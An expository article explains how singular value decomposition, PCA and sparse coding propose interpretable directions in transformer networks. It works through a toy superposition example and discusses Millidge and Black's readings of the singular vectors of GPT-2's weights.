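# Sparse coding and singular value decomposition as tools for finding interpretable directions in neural networks

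## Why look for directions rather than neurons?

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer into an output. Training adjusts the network's weights (its stored parameters) only to improve the outputs, so any meaning the intermediate numbers have is a by-product. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover that meaning and the computation behind it.

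Researchers use singular value decomposition (SVD) and sparse coding as an early step in interpreting a neural network. Both tools propose directions in the network's internal space that might each stand for something a person can name, and neither needs a person to specify beforehand what to look for. SVD breaks a matrix into orthogonal directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along each. Sparse coding looks for a large set of directions from which it can rebuild each data point using only a few at a time. Since a network already has thousands of separate neurons to examine, the search for directions needs a justification.

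### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a way that suits interpretability work, and four objects from that description are enough here.

The first is the **residual stream**, a running vector that the network keeps for each token. It starts as an entry in a lookup table, and every layer adds something to it:

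stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Each layer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear map and adds its result back through another. The stream itself does no processing. It is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. An activation vector is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer for one token.

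**Attention heads** move information from one token to another. Each head computes how much the current token should draw on each earlier token, and a separate, fixed linear map determines what information the head moves. This map is the product W_O W_V, called the head's OV matrix. The value matrix W_V projects the earlier token's stream vector into a smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and the output matrix W_O maps the result back to the width of the stream. If a head attends entirely to one earlier token with stream vector x, it adds W_O W_V x to the current token's stream. Heads in the same layer work independently, and their outputs add up.

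An **MLP layer** (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Its input weights turn the stream vector into one number per neuron, and a nonlinear function acts on each number. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output weights then turn the results back into a vector of stream width. So every neuron has an input vector, which sets what it responds to, and an output vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its response. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

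The last part of the network is the **output embedding**, a matrix with one vector for each vocabulary item. The network multiplies the final stream vector by this matrix to give each item a score, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

### The trouble with neurons

If each neuron represented one thing, interpreting a network would mostly mean listing what each neuron represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) imagine an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red, another only for left-facing curves and a third only for dog snouts. Some neurons in real vision networks come close to this, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the architecture fixes the coordinate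 axes while training determines the meaningful directions, and nothing forces the two to match. A single coordinate can then cut across several meaningful directions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

The residual stream presents a more basic difficulty because it has no neurons. Rotating the whole space, and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it to compensate, would change the coordinates without changing the network's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect any particular coordinate to mean anything. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. This makes it possible for features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

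Researchers now disagree about how bad MLP neurons are as units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons used the MLP layer's output, after the output weights, where the axes no longer have a special status. They instead used the neurons' activations just before those weights, in Llama 3.1 8B. On a test of subject-verb agreement, this made the set of units needed to reproduce the model's behaviour about 100 times smaller. With a better method for choosing units, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. That is about as few units as with features from a sparse autoencoder, the neural-network form of sparse coding.

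Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for small groups of neurons that recur across ten million prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Setting these six to zero changed the model's predictions heavily, with a median KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of 4.99. When they instead kept the six, plus four neurons that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the predictions barely changed, with a divergence of 0.053.

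This is good evidence that some behaviours depend on few neurons, but weaker evidence that a person can interpret neurons one at a time. The six "an" neurons are mostly redundant, so removing any one of them does almost no damage. Under the loosest criterion, that a group accounts for the contribution of at least one layer, the groups covered 10.3% of held-out prompts. Both studies also get their sparse results from MLP neurons, so the case for looking for directions in the residual stream is unchanged. A neuron is itself a direction that lies along an axis, so a search over directions can still find neurons if they are the right units.

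### Features as directions

A direction here is a unit vector in activation space. Its dot product with an activation vector is the activation's component along that direction, which measures how strongly the direction is present. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. This definition is not firm. Elhage and colleagues consider three possible definitions in the toy-model paper and mostly use one of them, roughly that a feature is something to which a large enough network would devote a neuron.

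The link between features and directions is an assumption, usually called the linear representation hypothesis. In the formulation of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, each feature i has a strength z_i on a given text and a fixed vector a_i, and the activation vector is the sum

z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_m a_m

The strengths can depend on the text in complicated, nonlinear ways, but the activation vector must be a linear function of the strengths. In a familiar example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if gender were a direction one could add.

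*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and the survey lists dozens of papers that assume it to justify linear tools, including sparse autoencoders.

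Whether a representation counts as linear can also depend on the feature chosen. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could recover whether a square held a black or a white stone only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear code. But they reached 99% when the feature was whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

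SVD and sparse coding return directions for any set of activations, so the fact that they return directions is not evidence that the assumption holds.

### Superposition, with three features in two dimensions

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues showed in "Toy Models of Superposition" that small networks learn to do this. Their network compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter vector h = Wx and is trained to reconstruct x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a learned offset. In two dimensions, a network given five features of unequal importance that were always active kept only the two most important,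 at right angles. When the five features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon.

A smaller case is enough to see how this works, and it will serve for both methods. Take three features in two dimensions, with directions

g1 = (1, 0), g2 = (−1/2, √3/2), g3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

and suppose that exactly one is active at a time, at strength 1. The three arrows point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, which Elhage and colleagues give as the optimal arrangement for three equally important, equally sparse features.

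Now let g2 be active. The activation vector is then (−1/2, √3/2), and its component along g1 is

1 × (−1/2) + 0 × (√3/2) = −1/2

The first feature is absent, yet reading along its direction gives −1/2 instead of 0. This is interference. Garg and colleagues call it negative when, as here, one feature's presence lowers the reading of another, and positive when it raises it. The full set of readings is:

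| Component along | g1 active | g2 active | g3 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| g2 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| g3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

Negative interference does no harm in this case because a ReLU turns every −1/2 into 0 and leaves the 1s unchanged, so the readings are exactly right. The original coordinates do worse. The first coordinate is 1, −1/2 and −1/2 for the three features, so it does not distinguish the second feature from the third. The second coordinate is 0, about 0.87 and about −0.87, so it responds to two unrelated features with opposite signs. Both coordinates are polysemantic, even though the underlying code is orderly.

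All of this depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active together. If g1 and g2 are active at once, the activation vector is (1/2, √3/2), and the readings along g1 and g2 both fall to 1/2. If all three features are active, their vectors cancel to (0, 0), so all three readings are 0.

Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are active on any input, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to recover every feature to within a fixed error with a dot product. For a fixed k, the number of features that fit therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the decoder can be nonlinear, classical results on compressed sensing show that only about k log(m/k) dimensions are needed. So a network can store a feature linearly even if no single dot product recovers it well. These theorems only show what is possible, and Elhage and colleagues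 are unsure how much of the geometry of their toy models carries over to real networks.

For the triangle, sparse coding can find g1, g2 and g3 from the activation vectors alone. SVD cannot find all three, because it returns at most two directions in a two-dimensional space.

### Weights or activations

Both tools can be applied to a network's weights or to its activations. The weights, such as an OV matrix or the output weights of an MLP layer, are the same for every input, so decomposing them requires no text and describes what the network can do to any input. Activations are produced only when the network runs on an input. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, for example, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) collect activation vectors from a body of text and treat each as a sparse sum of unknown directions. This kind of decomposition describes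 what the network did on that sample, so it cannot include a feature that never came up there.

Weights avoid the sampling problem, but they do not show which inputs actually occur or which features are active together. Superposition makes this worse. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note presented as preliminary, argues that when features overlap, the weights between them overlap too. Some of the resulting connections affect the output but serve no purpose, and may even make the network slightly worse. Someone who reads only the weights cannot easily tell these connections from useful ones.

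### Readable directions and used directions

The easiest way to interpret a direction in the residual stream is token-space projection. We multiply the direction by the output embedding, as if it were the final residual stream vector, and see which vocabulary items score highest. If they are "pancakes", "coffee" and "bread", the direction probably has to do with breakfast. The technique was first used on activations, under the name logit lens. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended it to all the weights of a transformer, including the OV matrices.

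One weakness of the projection is that it skips every layer between the direction and the output. Dar and colleagues also leave out biases and the rescaling step (layer normalisation) that precedes each layer. The projection is least reliable early in the network. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the model BLOOM, the top item in more than half of the earlier layers is often just the input token. People are also good at finding themes in short lists of words, so they may see one in the top twenty items for a random direction.

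Even a perfectly clear list doesn't show whether the network uses the direction. Until someone tests this, the direction is only a candidate feature. To test it, one can remove the direction's component from the activations (ablation), or replace it with the value from a run on different text (patching), and see whether the output changes as it should if the proposed meaning is right. Rai and colleagues warn that using zeros as the replacement can push the network into states that never occurred in training, making the output worse for reasons unrelated to the feature.

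A model does not always use the information that can be read from its activations. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a direction in Google's Gemma model that indicates whether a gain or loss in the prompt counts as realised. The direction also worked on new prompts, but pushing the activations along it did not reliably change how risky the model's choices were. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features that a linear classifier relies on with the features to which the model's output is sensitive. Removing features that belonged to both groups flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the classifier relied on.

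How well a classifier can read information from a model's activations doesn't always show whether those activations affect the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching the objects' tokens changed the answer, although a classifier could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, a classifier could read the count from the objects' tokens with high accuracy, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

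## How does singular value decomposition choose directions?

Singular value decomposition splits any real matrix M into three factors:

M = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are orthogonal unit vectors in the matrix's input space, and the columns of U are orthogonal unit vectors in its output space. These are the singular vectors. Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, none of them negative. Multiplying the factors out gives a sum that is easier to interpret:

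M = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

Here r is the rank of M, the number of singular values above zero. When M acts on a vector x, each term takes the dot product of x with v_i, multiplies it by σ_i and writes the result along u_i. If M is the OV matrix of an attention head, v_i is a direction the head reads from the earlier token's stream, and u_i is the direction it writes to in the current token's stream. Each term is a bit like a neuron with an input vector and an output vector but no nonlinear function.

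The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1, with singular vectors v_1 = u_1 = (1, 1)/√2 and v_2 = u_2 = (1, −1)/√2. For the input (1, 0), the first term contributes (1.5, 1.5) and the second (0.5, −0.5), which add up to the correct output, (2, 1).

Singular value decomposition chooses directions by a greedy search. The first input direction v_1 is the unit vector that M stretches most, and Mv_1 has length σ_1 and direction u_1. Then v_2 is the unit vector that M stretches most among those orthogonal to v_1, and so on. The search only requires the input directions to be orthogonal, but the output directions turn out to be orthogonal too. If Mv_1 and Mv_2 were not orthogonal, turning v_1 slightly towards or away from v_2 would make Mv_1 longer, so v_1 would not be the unit vector that M stretches most.

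By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping only the first k terms gives the best rank-k approximation of M, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from M's entries. This sum equals the sum of the squared singular values of the missing terms. In the example, the first term is a matrix with 1.5 in every entry. Each entry is off by 0.5, so the squared error is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is σ_2².

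The optimality of the approximation determines which k-dimensional subspace to keep, but any other set of axes for that subspace would give the same approximation. The individual axes come from the greedy search, so optimality is no reason to expect each axis to be interpretable.

### Principal components and centring

To apply SVD to activations, we stack n activation vectors as the rows of a matrix X. The columns of V are then directions in activation space, while U only records how strongly each token's activation lies along each of them. The directions depend on X only through its second-moment matrix,

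XᵀX/n = V(Σ²/n)Vᵀ

The v_i are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions it rescales without turning. Its eigenvalue for v_i, σ_i²/n, is the average squared component of the activations along v_i.

If we first subtract the mean activation from every row, the second-moment matrix becomes the covariance matrix, the eigenvalues become variances, and SVD becomes principal component analysis (PCA). *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes PCA as building new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. So the first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which the activations vary most, and the second (PC2) is the direction of greatest variance among those orthogonal to PC1.

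Centring matters because the second-moment matrix is the covariance matrix plus mmᵀ, where m is the mean activation. If m is long, this term dominates and the first singular vector mostly describes the activations' location rather than their spread. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) shows that the first eigenvector of uncentred data tends to line up with the mean. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) identifies a harmless case, in which PC1 is already parallel to the mean and centring changes the first singular value but none of the directions.

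### The three features again

In the previous section's example, three features lie in two dimensions, at g1 = (1, 0), g2 = (−1/2, √3/2) and g3 = (−1/2, −√3/2), and exactly one is active at a time. Each activation vector is therefore g1, g2 or g3, and the second-moment matrix is the average of g_i g_iᵀ, weighted by how often each feature is active.

If all three are equally frequent, the off-diagonal entries cancel and both diagonal entries are

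(1/3)(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 1/2 and (1/3)(0 + 3/4 + 3/4) = 1/2

The matrix is half the identity, so the average squared component is 1/2 along every direction in the plane, and every pair of orthogonal directions is an equally good answer. A computer will still print one pair, but the choice depends on the algorithm and on rounding. Centring does not change this, because the mean is already zero.

Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 also have half the identity as their second-moment matrix, although they contain no separate features. Activations that are (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half have the same matrix, but contain two orthogonal features. Uncentred SVD chooses directions from this matrix alone, so it ranks all directions equally in all three data sets and cannot distinguish between them.

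Now let g1 occur half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. The off-diagonal entries still cancel, and the diagonal entries are

1/2 + (1/4)(1/4 + 1/4) = 5/8 and (1/4)(3/4 + 3/4) = 3/8

The first direction is (1, 0), which is g1. The second is (0, 1), which is none of the features. Activations of g2 have a component of about 0.87 along it, activations of g3 have about −0.87, and activations of g1 have 0, so this direction separates g2 from g3. This happens because g2 and g3 have the same component along g1, −1/2, and once we remove it, the remaining parts point in opposite directions.

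g1, g2 and g3 are all 120 degrees apart, so g2 and g3 are no more opposed to each other than either is to g1. However, someone who projected (0, 1) into token space might well find it readable, with words related to g2 at one end of the vocabulary ranking and words related to g3 at the other. They might then wrongly conclude that the network treats g2 and g3 as opposites.

Even the success with g1 depends on the frequencies. If g1 occurs a fifth of the time and the others two fifths each, the eigenvalue for (1, 0) falls to 2/5 and the one for (0, 1) rises to 3/5, so the contrast now comes first.

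With frequencies 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the mean activation is (1/4, 0). It points along g1, so this is the harmless case, and centring only reduces the first eigenvalue from 5/8 to 9/16. If the network adds a constant offset of (0, 2) to every activation, the first direction without centring becomes about (0.13, 0.99), almost exactly the direction of the new mean. Centring removes the offset and makes g1 the first direction again.

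### Limits on what SVD can return

SVD cannot return more directions than the rank of the matrix. For activations, the rank is at most the number of dimensions. For an OV matrix, it is at most the size of the head, so a head of size 64 gives at most 64 pairs of directions, however wide the residual stream is. When features are in superposition, there are more of them than dimensions, so SVD will miss some whatever the data.

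Each singular vector after the first must also be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones. As the contrast between g2 and g3 shows, a later singular vector can be a real pattern in the data and still be an artefact of this constraint.

SVD does not determine the signs of the singular vectors, because replacing u_i by −u_i and v_i by −v_i leaves the term σ_i u_i v_iᵀ unchanged. This loses information about features, since a feature such as "the text is in French" can be present or absent but has no obvious negative. A person reading a singular vector has to look at both ends of its vocabulary ranking and decide which one, if either, is meaningful. For a weight matrix, the two signs flip together, so it remains clear which end of the input direction goes with which end of the output direction.

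A more serious problem arises when two singular values are equal. Their two terms are then σ(u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ). Rotate both pairs by the same angle θ:

u_1′ = cos θ u_1 + sin θ u_2, u_2′ = −sin θ u_1 + cos θ u_2

v_1′ = cos θ v_1 + sin θ v_2, v_2′ = −sin θ v_1 + cos θ v_2

When we multiply out u_1′v_1′ᵀ + u_2′v_2′ᵀ, the cross terms cancel, and since cos² θ + sin² θ = 1, the sum is again u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ. The rotated vectors are still orthogonal, so every θ gives an equally valid SVD of the same matrix, and only the plane that the vectors span is well defined.

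Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties cause nearly the same problem. Suppose g1 has a frequency of 34% and the other two features have 33% each. The eigenvalues are 0.505 and 0.495, and the first direction is g1. If g2 has the 34% instead, the first direction is g2, so a shift of one percentage point turns the first direction by 60 degrees (ignoring sign). In a random sample of 1,000 tokens, the observed frequency of a feature that truly occurs a third of the time is typically off by about 1.5 points, so the first direction depends mostly on chance. With true frequencies of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the same sample size would typically move the first direction by only about two degrees.

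Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a general bound. If E is the error in a covariance matrix, the angle θ between the true and the estimated eigenvector satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / gap

where ‖E‖ is the most that E can stretch a unit vector, and the gap is the distance from the eigenvalue to its nearest neighbour. They prove a similar bound for singular vectors, using the gaps between squared singular values. These are worst-case guarantees, and the real error is often smaller. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, obtain a better bound for errors that are uncorrelated with the matrix. Still, no bound of this kind rescues a direction whose gap is close to zero.

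Randomness can affect the singular vectors of trained weights as well as those of activations. A weight matrix involves no sampling, but training leaves some randomness in it. If two singular values are close, a slightly different matrix that does almost the same job can have quite different singular vectors. It is therefore worth checking the spacing of the singular values before interpreting individual vectors, including those of GPT-2's weight matrices.

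Finally, singular value decomposition ranks directions by size. For weights, σ_i is the factor by which the matrix multiplies an input along v_i. A direction with a large σ_i may hardly matter if inputs along it are rare. For activations, the ranking favours whatever is frequent or large. A rare feature can therefore be important to the output but contribute very little variance. The first principal component of a language model's activations can also dominate the variance without representing any single feature.

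### When the singular vectors are the features

There is a case in which PCA finds exactly the right directions. As before, let each activation be a sum of feature directions a_i with strengths z_i. The covariance matrix is then the sum, over all pairs i and j, of Cov(z_i, z_j) a_i a_jᵀ. If the strengths are uncorrelated, only the terms with i = j remain:

Var(z_1) a_1 a_1ᵀ + Var(z_2) a_2 a_2ᵀ + … + Var(z_m) a_m a_mᵀ

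If the a_i are also orthogonal, each a_i is an eigenvector and Var(z_i) is its eigenvalue. If the variances differ clearly, the eigenvectors are unique up to sign, and PCA returns the features in order of variance.

For example, suppose two independent features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), one active half the time and the other a tenth of the time, both at strength 1. Their variances are 0.25 and 0.09, and PCA recovers both directions. SVD without centring finds directions about seven degrees away from them, because two features that are never negative have a positive average product even when they are independent.

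All three conditions are needed. If two orthogonal features have equal variances and tend to occur together, PC1 is their sum and PC2 is their difference, so neither component is a feature. A similar argument applies to weight matrices. If a matrix reads features along orthogonal directions, writes them to orthogonal directions and applies a clearly different gain to each, its singular vectors are those directions. Features in superposition are not orthogonal, so they don't meet these conditions.

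### Latent semantic analysis and rotated axes

Researchers used SVD to find structure in text long before transformers existed. In *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (1990), Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues wanted a search engine to find relevant documents that share no words with the query. They built a matrix of word counts, with a row for each term and a column for each document, and kept only its 50 to 100 largest singular values and their vectors. Terms, documents and queries became vectors in a space with that many dimensions, where the engine could compare them by angle.

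Deerwester and colleagues illustrate the method with the titles of nine technical memos, five on human-computer interaction and four on graph theory. For the query "human computer interaction", matching words finds only three of the five relevant titles. In the two-dimensional SVD space, all five lie close to the query and none of the graph theory titles do. The researchers say they chose the example so that two dimensions would be enough.

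"Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis" calls the factors "artificial concepts" but does not try to interpret their axes. It uses them only to compare vectors, and rotating the axes does not change the angle between two vectors. The method can therefore work well even if no single axis means anything, so good search results are evidence only about the subspace.

Evangelopoulos (2013), in *Latent semantic analysis*, notes that relatively few studies interpret the dimensions, and that the original dimensions typically correspond to words in complex ways. To make the axes easier to interpret, researchers often use varimax, a method borrowed from factor analysis in psychology. It keeps the subspace that SVD found but rotates the axes inside it so that, as far as possible, each axis has a few large entries and many close to zero. Evangelopoulos applied it to 15 abstracts from a cognitive science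 journal, keeping three dimensions. The word stems with the highest weights on the rotated axes were "decision-", "languag-" and "concept-", and the axes corresponded well to the journal's own three topics: decision making, linguistics and philosophy. Such a clean result is not surprising, because the data set is tiny and its three topics are distinct.

*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) argues that statisticians' long-standing objection to such rotations, that none can be correct because all fit the data equally well, only holds for Gaussian factors. A cloud of independent Gaussian factors with equal variances looks the same from every angle. If the factors are independent but usually zero and occasionally large, the cloud has streaks, and varimax can turn the axes to line up with them. The paper requires each factor to have a higher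 kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) than a Gaussian, and proves that any factor that is zero more than five sixths of the time meets this condition. In a matrix of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and 102,660 words, the leading principal components showed such streaks at an angle to the axes, and varimax aligned the axes with the streaks.

Sparsity provides information about directions that is missing from the second moments. The amount of data needed to use that information depends on how far the factors are from Gaussian. In Han (2022), *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, the sample size that guarantees recovery grows without limit as the factors' kurtosis approaches that of a Gaussian.

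Varimax still returns orthogonal axes, and no more of them than SVD supplied. On the equal-frequency triangle, every rotation of the axes is equally good by the varimax criterion. For this data, varimax amounts to maximising the sum of the fourth powers of the three points' coordinates, and that sum is 9/4 for every rotation.

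## Are the singular vectors of GPT-2's weights readable?

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI company Conjecture applied SVD to the weights of GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI, and projected the singular vectors into token space. They reported that most vectors gave lists of words with a clear common theme. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) credits them with the idea of factorising the weight matrices before projecting them into token space.

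Millidge and Black were looking for a better unit of analysis than the neuron. Dar and colleagues had published themed word lists for individual neurons. When Millidge and Black tried the same code, most neurons gave a mixture of unrelated words, so they concluded that the published lists were cherry-picked. They judged about 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later layers to be highly interpretable.

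### From a weight matrix to a list of words

The procedure needs no text and no training:

1. Choose a weight matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, and compute its SVD.
2. Keep the singular vectors that have the width of the stream, starting with the largest singular value.
3. Project each vector into token space, which in GPT-2 gives a score to each of about 50,000 vocabulary items.
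4. Read the items with the highest scores, and those with the lowest too, since the sign is arbitrary.

In an MLP layer, the residual-stream singular vectors of the input weights are directions that the layer reads, and those of the output weights are directions that it writes. An OV matrix has the width of the residual stream on both sides, so it has singular vectors for both what the head reads and what it writes. Molina (2023) notes in *Traveling Words* that Millidge and Black only considered the ones for writing.

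GPT-2 suits the method because its last step is a single matrix multiplication. Dar and colleagues point out that models such as BERT and T5 have a small nonlinear network before the output embedding, which a projection into token space would skip. Most of the examples come from GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, and therefore 384 OV matrices. Each matrix has at most 64 pairs of singular vectors.

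### Themes in heads and MLP layers

An attention head often has a broad subject, and its singular vectors cover different parts of it. In layer 22, head 10, the second vector corresponds to words about writing, the third and fourth to kinds of recording, the fifth and sixth to journals and newspapers, and the seventh to social media, especially Twitter. The vectors of head 8 in the same layer correspond to places, except for one about computer operating systems. Other heads are less clearly organised, such as head 2, whose vectors correspond to punctuation patterns or to nothing recognisable.

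Head 3 of layer 22 has no overall subject, but many of its vectors have clear and unrelated themes, including rain, dogs and the undead. One of its directions has words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. Millidge and Black suggest that opposites like these rarely occur together, so a network can store them on one axis with little interference. They expected to find the same pairs in the residual stream's activations but did not test this. SVD can also produce such a contrast by itself, as it did with g2 and g3 in the triangle example, so the lists are weak evidence that the network treats fire and ice as opposites.

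The first singular vector usually has no theme, with the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other. In head 3 the rare tokens ranked highest, and a reader of the study later recognised two of them, "GoldMagikarp" and "Skydragon", as tokens now known to be very infrequent. Brown, who had applied SVD to the weights of the vision model VGG-16, replied that its top direction was also systematically less interpretable than the rest and tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture that many classes of image share. This may be because SVD finds the direction with the largest effect first, and that direction reflects whatever most inputs have in common. Whether a frequency axis counts as "uninterpretable" depends on the definition, since a language model needs to make common words more likely than rare ones.

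Most singular vectors of the MLP layers have one theme each, but a single layer covers many subjects, such as politics and online business. Millidge and Black attribute this range to each layer having to handle more, since there are only 24 MLP layers but 384 attention heads. The MLP vectors also stay readable past the 50th in the ranking, further down than those of the heads, but tend to be unreadable by about the 100th.

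The method failed on query-key matrices, which determine how strongly a head attends to each earlier token. Millidge and Black think these matrices mostly handle syntax and position. An induction head, for example, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. This rule applies to any token, so a list of words for a direction would look meaningless even if the direction were important. Molina later found a few clear pairs in the first layer of GPT-2 small, such as programming terms matched with "Python", but no head with a consistent subject.

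### Counting the readable directions

Millidge and Black spent about six hours labelling 960 directions by hand, the first 40 input directions of every MLP layer in GPT-2 medium. They called a direction interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected borderline cases and lists that mixed several themes. The share of interpretable directions rose almost steadily with depth. The first vector was usually unreadable, the middle-ranked ones were interpretable most often, and the share fell again towards the 40th.

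At that speed, the first 50 directions of every OV matrix would have taken about 100 hours, so Millidge and Black automated the job with GPT-3, a larger OpenAI model. They presented each word list as a question from a verbal aptitude test and asked GPT-3 for a common theme. They then used a second prompt, the verifier, to ask whether the theme fitted the list. A direction counted as interpretable only if GPT-3 found a theme and then confirmed that it fitted. They ran this on the first 30 directions of the input and output weights of every MLP layer in GPT-2 small, medium and large, over 4,000 directions in total. The share of interpretable directions rose from about 40–50% in the early layers to 80–90% in the later ones, with no clear difference between the models. It stayed at about 70–80% across ranks, from the first direction to the thirtieth.

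The two methods give consistent results for depth but not for rank, which Millidge and Black call a major inconsistency. They do not resolve it, but the GPT-3 prompt may partly explain it. One of the prompt's worked examples lists fifteen very common tokens, beginning with "the", a comma and "and", and the sample answer says that most are prepositions, though only five are. First singular vectors typically produce such lists, so GPT-3 had an example of accepting them, whereas the human labellers rejected them. The automatic labels also stop at rank 30, so they do not cover the last ten ranks of the hand-labelled range, where the share was falling.

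There are other reasons to think 70–80% is a generous estimate. GPT-3 tended to produce themes even for unreadable lists, and the verifier only partly corrected this. Its answers also depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. When one example was about fire, it sometimes gave fire as the theme of unrelated lists. Millidge and Black had no correct labels to check GPT-3's answers against, and on some lists they preferred its answer to their own.

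Any such percentage also needs a base rate. As a control, Millidge and Black applied the procedure to matrices of Gaussian random numbers and saw no semantic structure, so the clearest lists are unlikely to be accidents. But they report no count for the random matrices, and the GPT-3 labeller needed this control more than the human readers did, because it was prone to inventing themes. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) did score both trained and shuffled matrices, using a small model, Pythia 125M. Most singular vectors of the trained OV matrices were no more readable than those of the shuffled ones, but a minority scored much higher.

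### Searching the weights for a concept

Millidge and Black also ran the projection backwards, turning a set of words into a vector in the residual stream's space and looking for the singular vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it. A threshold of 0.15 worked well in practice. This is fairly strict, since the cosine similarity of two random directions in GPT-2 medium's 1,024-dimensional stream typically has a magnitude of about 0.03. A search using words about fire found the fire direction, as well as directions for ice and rain, which had strongly negative similarities.

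When Millidge and Black searched using a singular vector's own top tokens as the query, the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the original. The top tokens therefore recovered only about a quarter of the direction's squared length (0.5² = 0.25). Part of the loss comes from converting between words and vectors, a step they expected to improve. Still, a word list that looks complete to a reader may leave much of the direction undescribed.

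### Removing a singular vector

Since SVD writes a matrix as a sum of terms, removing one direction is easy:

M′ = M − σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

This rank-one edit deletes what the matrix does along one pair of directions and leaves every other term unchanged. Unlike ROME, a method for editing facts in a model's weights, it needs no optimisation.

Millidge and Black gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire" and removed the singular vectors of layer 22, head 3, one at a time. Removing the fire vector lowered the log-probability of "fire" substantially more than removing the others did. Removing a vector about ice raised it. They took this as a sign that the head stores fire and ice as opposites. However, a rank-one edit removes both the positive and negative directions of a singular vector, so the ice vector must be a different one from the fire vector. The rise shows that the ice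 vector's term was lowering the score for "fire" on that prompt.

The edit is also less independent of the word lists than it seems. Suppose the head attends with weight a to an earlier token with stream vector x. The edit then removes the vector a σ_i (v_i · x) u_i from the current token's stream. If we ignore layer normalisation and the few operations that follow layer 22, the score of a vocabulary item with output vector e falls by

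a σ_i (v_i · x) (e · u_i)

The word list ranks words by the last factor, e · u_i. "Fire" was near the top of the list, so the edit would lower its score whenever the other factors were positive. The experiment also shows that they were positive on this prompt, which means that the head read something along v_i, and that the rest of the network did not cancel the effect. This is evidence that the network uses this direction, but it covers only one direction, close to the output, on a prompt chosen to bring out the effect.

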